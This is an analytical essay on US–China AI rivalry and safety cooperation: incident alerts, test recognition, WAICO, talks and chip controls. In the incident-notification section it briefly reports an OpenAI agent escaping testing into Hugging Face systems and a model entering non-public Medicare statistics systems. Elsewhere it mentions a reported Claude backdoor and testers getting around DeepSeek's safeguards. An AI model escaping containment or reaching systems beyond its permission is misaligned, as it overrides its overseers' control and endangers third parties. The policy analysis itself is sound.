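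But he hasn't given up the case for an American lead. The September essay also says that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". That month he told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China" (quoted in Shultz, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, 2026). In January he had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). In his latest reported position, he opposes a pause by the United States alone and would support one only if it were global and verifiable and included China (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 7 December 2026).

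Bauschard sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while seeking an overwhelming advantage in it. Amodei's side would naturally reply that a person can fear both a runaway system and a dictatorship that has AI, and want a lead in order to have time to be careful.

A practical problem is that Amodei is asking China to slow down alongside the United States while also asking Washington to deny China the chips it needs to catch up. Anthropic told the Senate in December 2025 that access to those chips was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). To Beijing, a freeze on these terms could look like an agreement to stay in second place. Xue and Amodei both want limits that cover both countries, but Amodei also wants to secure the American lead, and Xue has not endorsed a pause.

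### What Xue's official posts prove

Stoll wrote that Tsinghua works closely with the Chinese government and military, and linked the university to cyber-espionage against the United States. She also quoted Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence company Palantir, who said that China was "desperate to use the left" to set America back. Grogan wrote that the presence of Xue and Zeng legitimised China's approach to AI.

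Supporters of racing can distrust Xue's argument without believing he is lying. He is a counsellor to China's cabinet and can't easily contradict his government in public, so outsiders can learn little from his agreement with it. China is behind and would gain if the US slowed down. Xue also has no power to commit China to anything.

The posts Xue holds matter more for some of his claims than for others. People don't need to trust him to judge whether the dangers of AI cross borders. Tegmark and Krueger argued on the same panel that they do, and did so more forcefully than he did. His posts matter more when he describes his own country. He told Sanders that China had built a multi-layer system of AI rules, including voluntary commitments by companies, which had weaknesses but worked. Americans should look for other evidence before accepting that account. His posts would matter most if he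 offered a bargain, because its value would depend on whether China could and would keep it. Xue offered none, and a promise from Beijing would need checking whoever delivered it.

Xue's ties to the Chinese government are useful in one way, because what he says may give some idea of what Beijing would discuss. Americans would learn nothing about the government's intentions if a Chinese dissident made the same case for cooperation.

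American speakers have interests too. When another Washington Post editorial called one of Sanders's proposals his worst yet, he replied that Jeff Bezos, who owns the paper, was spending $200 billion on AI and robotics, Common Dreams reported. That spending might explain the editorial's position, but it doesn't refute its argument. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a stronger point about Amodei, whose company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and a financial stake is relevant to that question.

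AI companies also helped to popularise the race framing, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and with many members from the industry, warned Americans about China's progress. It recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties with commercial AI suppliers. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, in 2021 and 2022, general concern about the misuse of advanced AI turned into concern about China in particular.

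Other people have used this history to answer the hawks, though Xue did not do so on the panel. It is a reason to examine the race framing closely, since some of those who promoted it stood to profit. But a company can profit from a real threat, so the commission's membership doesn't refute its warning, just as Xue's job doesn't refute his argument.

### Whether restraint would bind both sides

"We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, in remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, likewise said that Sanders's data centre moratorium would give China an edge, and called it "idiocy". Anthropic has similarly warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). In *Bernie the Dupe*, a Wall Street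 Journal opinion newsletter, Butler argues that the Soviet Union often broke its arms agreements and that only credible American force made it comply.

This is a strong argument against the moratorium. An American law would be public and wouldn't bind anyone in China, where a secret project might stay hidden. The argument is much weaker against joint safety standards, which Xue did propose and which don't require either country to stop building. But Xue may want more than standards. Zeng told the panel that he, Tegmark and Xue had all backed a statement on stopping superintelligence, and a stop that covered only one country would do very little good.

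Tegmark gave the panel's main reply to the problem of trust. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not trust each other, he said, but each knew that the other did not want to die in a nuclear war. If both governments come to believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it, neither will want to build it. This argument depends on both governments holding that belief, since a government that expects to keep control would not have this reason to hold back.

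Krueger replied that Washington had never seriously asked China to stop. There is some evidence that asking would fail. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). But the same article reports that Beijing had released its own updated AI risk framework. A government that rejects a rival's plan may still accept one it helped to design.

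Butler's history also supports less than he claims. If American force made the Soviets comply, then agreements with an untrusted adversary can work when cheating is detected and punished. His objection would then be a demand for verification and enforcement, which is close to Amodei's condition for a pause. Whether anyone could verify a pause in AI development is a separate problem, which a shared interest in safety doesn't solve.

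### Competing and talking at the same time

Some people accept most of the case for an American lead and still want cooperation on safety. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, fears that the spread of Chinese AI abroad will bring propaganda and surveillance. But Stanford HAI reports that he also warned congressional staff at a Stanford training camp against a race to the bottom, and recommended that the US and China look for common ground on dangerous AI, as they might on arms control. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Axios that Washington must talk to China from a position of strength.

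Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, think neither country is ready to slow down but they have plenty to discuss. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) adds that the United States can have a security interest in AI safety without trusting China or sharing its frontier models. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that talks would succeed if each side could see what the other fears and how it is responding to those fears, so that suspicion doesn't become an excuse for recklessness.

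This position is close to Xue's distinction between the rivalry and the "safe zones" within it, but it is easier to defend because it doesn't include his claim that the race is an inaccurate narrative. It also offers less. If haste is the main danger, exchanging information without slowing down would not reduce that danger.

The way supporters of safety talks sell them at home creates another difficulty. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argue that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may win over sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to reveal less. A social media account tied to China's state broadcaster has already warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. Thorbecke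 wants the talks kept separate from the economic contest between the two countries, but Washington chose its Treasury Secretary to lead them.

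## What US–China competition and talks have shown

On the Sanders panel, Xue proposed "safe zones" for joint safety work. His October essay is more specific, calling for the two governments to tell each other about dangers in frontier models, countries to accept one another's safety tests, and scientists to keep channels of communication open regardless of geopolitical tensions. He also divides the work among the UN, standards bodies, the great powers and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China started WAICO, which opened in Shanghai in July 2026.

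His colleague Xiao Qian has described more fully what a safe zone would need. In an August article for Foreign Policy, she wrote that Chinese and American researchers had fewer and fewer chances to talk directly, and asked for "safe venues", online or in third countries, where they could compare methods and disagree without making their next trip abroad harder or getting their employers into trouble.

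### Warning each other

Xue expected notification of frontier-model risks to be the priority when official talks resumed. He calls it technical and non-political and thinks it could establish the most basic strategic trust.

In practice, a company that noticed its model had done something dangerous, or could, would tell its own government. If officials judged the matter serious enough, they would message a designated office in the other capital, which would warn anyone at risk. Xiao points out that this chain is weak because the people who understand the models mostly work in companies and universities, while only officials can act for the state. The speed of a hotline between capitals therefore depends on how quickly problems are reported inside each country. She suggests starting modestly, with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies.

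The information a government would have to disclose depends on the danger. If a model has escaped from a test, the other side needs to know how it behaves and how to recognise it. If a model has found a flaw in software that both countries use, the other side needs details of the flaw, which can also be used in an attack until someone repairs it. A government might well share the first kind of information but withhold the second.

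The receiving side could check a flaw it was told about, but not whether the sender had left anything out, because silence might mean either that nothing had happened or that somebody had hidden an incident. Some incidents become public anyway. Xiao cites an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and was contained with help from an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

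Other cases are harder to classify. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The company found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. The two governments have published nothing that settles whether Washington should have warned Beijing. The harm was small and fell on neither country, but people worried about loss of control want to hear about models going where they shouldn't during tests.

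Xue is too hopeful in calling all this non-political. Xiao recounts that China's national vulnerability database listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned the model internally. A notification channel would carry roughly this kind of report about a flaw in a rival's model, but this one became a reason to stop using an American product.

### Accepting each other's tests

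Under mutual recognition, if a Chinese laboratory tested a Chinese model and found that it gave no real help to someone trying to make a nerve agent, an American regulator would accept that finding instead of repeating the test. A Chinese regulator would do the same for American models. Xue thinks countries agree most in this area and that the politics are relatively manageable.

The two sides would first need the same definition of "real help" and tests of similar difficulty. The American testers of DeepSeek's model, for instance, used tricks to get around its safeguards. A laboratory that didn't use them would probably have reported fewer harmful answers, even if both groups had reported their results honestly.

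So each side would have to show the other its test questions, its testers' techniques and its scoring. That is risky, because a good set of questions about nerve agents is partly a guide to making them, and a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to pass. Agreeing on the method and keeping some questions secret would be safer, but each side would then have to trust questions it hadn't seen.

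Open weights make checking much easier. Americans can download a Chinese open-weight model and run whatever tests they like. The developers of the strongest American models keep the weights secret, so Chinese testers would have to rely on access the developers grant or on an American laboratory's reported results. As long as China's leading companies publish their weights, mutual recognition requires more trust from Beijing than from Washington. Xue doesn't mention this imbalance, though China could fairly bargain over it.

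Recognition also saves a developer a second test only where a government requires one. In a November commentary for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what to require of developers before they release a powerful system, because incident alerts come after something has gone wrong. He adds that an idea which has become American policy is an obstacle. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that President Trump warned in Shenzhen that month that regulation could hamper innovation.

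Bessent has said more about testing. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews. Such an exchange would help them find out whether their tests measure the same thing, though it wouldn't oblige either side to accept the other's results.

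### WAICO and the division of labour

Xue thinks global AI governance lacks a middle layer. In his account, the UN has legitimacy but acts slowly, the AI summits set agendas but bind nobody, and industry's own rules are flexible but leave companies unaccountable to the public. He hopes the gap will be filled by WAICO, which had 29 founding members and which 8 more countries have joined. He wants its first working groups to deal with AI-designed weapons of mass destruction, AI attacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of control.

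In the wider division of labour, the UN would concentrate on helping countries build up their own AI. Standards bodies and research institutes would handle technical standards and the recognition of tests, and the great powers would discuss the most sensitive matters in small, private talks. Xue asks, but does not answer, how the UN would come to accept a standards body's tests and how a bargain between great powers would become a rule for everyone. He warns that without answers the layers will only add to the fragmentation.

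He also assigns the recognition of tests to two bodies, since he lists it among WAICO's first tasks as well. A standards body seems better suited to it, because an arrangement that leaves out American laboratories would miss many of the most important models. According to Xiao, some people in Washington already see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI and chip supply chains. Xue's other early task for WAICO, large-scale training that builds on the popularity of Chinese open models, will not change their minds.

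China has courted American business too. In October, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang welcomed the participation of a group of foreign executives and academics, including Tim Cook, in developing WAICO, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). Executives can bring money and expertise, but they have no power to make the US government accept a test result.

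### The official talks

The US and Chinese governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, then none for more than two years. But in November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that nuclear weapons must always stay under human control, and after Xi met Donald Trump in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would pursue mutually beneficial AI cooperation. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua recounts this in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection that appeared a month after Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart the talks.

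Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the September meeting on the 20th at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, as Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reported. China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. In its account, the ministry gave details of tariffs and new councils for trade and investment but mentioned no result on AI.

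A few days later, at the summit in Washington, the two presidents agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence".

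This is close to what Xue predicted, but he wanted the two sides to share information about *risks*, which could include a model that has not yet done any harm. The summit's channel is for *incidents*, so a government could honour the agreement in full without disclosing that one of its companies had built an alarming model.

The presidents also left almost every detail open. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from the account tied to China's state broadcaster, listed the questions left for November: what counts as a serious risk, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, what it must share, and what happens if it stays silent. A person involved on the Chinese side told the account that there had been very little time in September. By 17 November the governments had still not announced a date for the next round, and a week later Abiri wrote only that it was set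 for that month. It is unclear whether officials held it before the month ended.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but it's hard to tell how far. In one interview, Bessent referred to "any military decisions", then "major military actions", then launching a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target might violate the first version but not the other two. Each government would also find it hard to tell whether a human on the other side had made the decision or just approved a machine's proposal.

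The rivalry hasn't made agreement impossible. The two governments first promised to talk, and within six months they had promised an alert channel and a rule about military AI. But neither the channel nor the rule requires a company to delay a model or lets one side inspect the other. Neither side has had to give up any advantage, so these promises do not yet test Xue's view that safety can be separated from the rivalry.

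### Fourteen unofficial rounds

Scholars from the two countries have been talking for much longer. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and Brookings have held 14 rounds of a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between scholars and former officials) since October 2019. Each side published project reports and three reports on AI terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues.

A hotline needs shared terminology, even if that seems a modest result for 14 rounds of talks. If one side says "loss of control" for what the other calls a "malfunction", an alert could cause the confusion it was meant to prevent. The scholars' definitions may have given officials a start, but they evidently didn't settle the matter, since the state broadcaster's account still put defining a serious risk at the top of the November agenda.

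Xiao also says that such talks continued quietly through the recent tensions, which is good evidence that experts can keep a safe zone open when governments aren't talking. There is much less evidence that the talks affect what governments do. The leaders' statement on nuclear weapons came after years of these discussions, but nothing in Sun's account links the statement to them. Xiao thinks the main obstacles to cooperation are political rather than technical, and if she is right, more talks among experts would not remove them.

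### Whether the rivalry has lowered safety

The most direct evidence for Xue's claim that race framing holds back safety rules comes from Trump. ChinaTechNews reported that when he agreed to the alert channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. However, Trump might have opposed those rules anyway and found China a convenient reason.

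Europe's behaviour suggests that the pressure to relax AI regulation doesn't come only from the US–China contest. Xue himself notes that the European Union, under pressure from industrial competition, agreed to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until the end of 2027. He concludes that most economies retreat from regulation when it conflicts with competitiveness. That weakens the case against the US–China rivalry in particular, since ordinary commercial competition seems able to produce the same retreat.

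Rivalry can also push governments to take safety more seriously, because a government that sees AI as a strategic weapon has some reason to check what it can do. In June the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum that treated AI safety as a national security issue, and Xiao says they promote evaluations of frontier models.

Nobody can observe what would have happened in these years without the US–China rivalry. American companies would still race one another, and so would Chinese ones, so a rushed release in either country doesn't show that the other country caused it.

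The Beijing laboratory Moonshot gave up some capability for safety during this competition. It removed cyberattack material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October. The change cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

This is a modest counterexample to the idea that competitors always drop safety. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement and still released a model far better at hacking. It also published the weights in November, so a skilled user could train some of the missing knowledge back in. Moonshot's motives are uncertain too. US officials had been considering extra security reviews of Chinese open models, so the rivalry itself may have given the company a reason to look careful.

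### Cyberattacks with cheap models

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). This supports Xue's claim that danger crosses borders, since a criminal in one country can use a model published in another to attack a hospital in a third.

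Bessent draws the opposite lesson from the same kind of attack. He told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A lead could help, because better models can find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker ones. But it wouldn't make it possible to recall a model that attackers have already downloaded, or prevent the resale of access, which both Chinese and American companies have to police.

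The British report also supports both men less than it might seem to. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Much of the remedy is therefore routine work that each country can do for itself, without a treaty or a lead in AI. A shared warning system would matter more for flaws that nobody yet knows how to fix.

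### Export rules on both sides

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Chinese laboratories had been renting chips abroad because they could not import them. The new rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

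*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. Going from a release every six months to one a year would raise the average age of a company's newest model from three months to six. That increase would be large compared with the whole gap between the countries, which Asia Society puts at two or three months. However, this is the worst case for a single company, and less frequent releases might each bring bigger improvements.

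The rule therefore probably lengthens the American lead, at least for a while, but it may matter less as China makes more of its own chips. Asia Times (2026) reported Chinese commentators as saying that further curbs will only push their companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent similarly said that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, while building up its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind.

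The rule probably deepens distrust as well. In August Xiao had asked both governments not to impose new technology restrictions immediately before talks, but Washington imposed some in the same month as the next round. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new curbs would test the détente. The presidents still met and, by Bessent's account, agreed on military AI. In the Armstrong model's terms, the rule has probably increased both the lead and the enmity, so its net effect on safety is unknown.

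On 16 October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers running restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or an app, and it exempts technology already released as open source. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

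These controls would do little to change who is ahead, because American companies don't depend on Chinese models the way Chinese companies depend on American chips. They could improve safety somewhat if officials used them to stop a dangerous model from leaving the country. But published technology is exempt, so officials couldn't use the controls to withdraw a model once its weights were public, and any check would have to come before release. The draft also weakens Xue's complaint about export controls, because Americans will find it harder to accept that complaint from a country with its own list.
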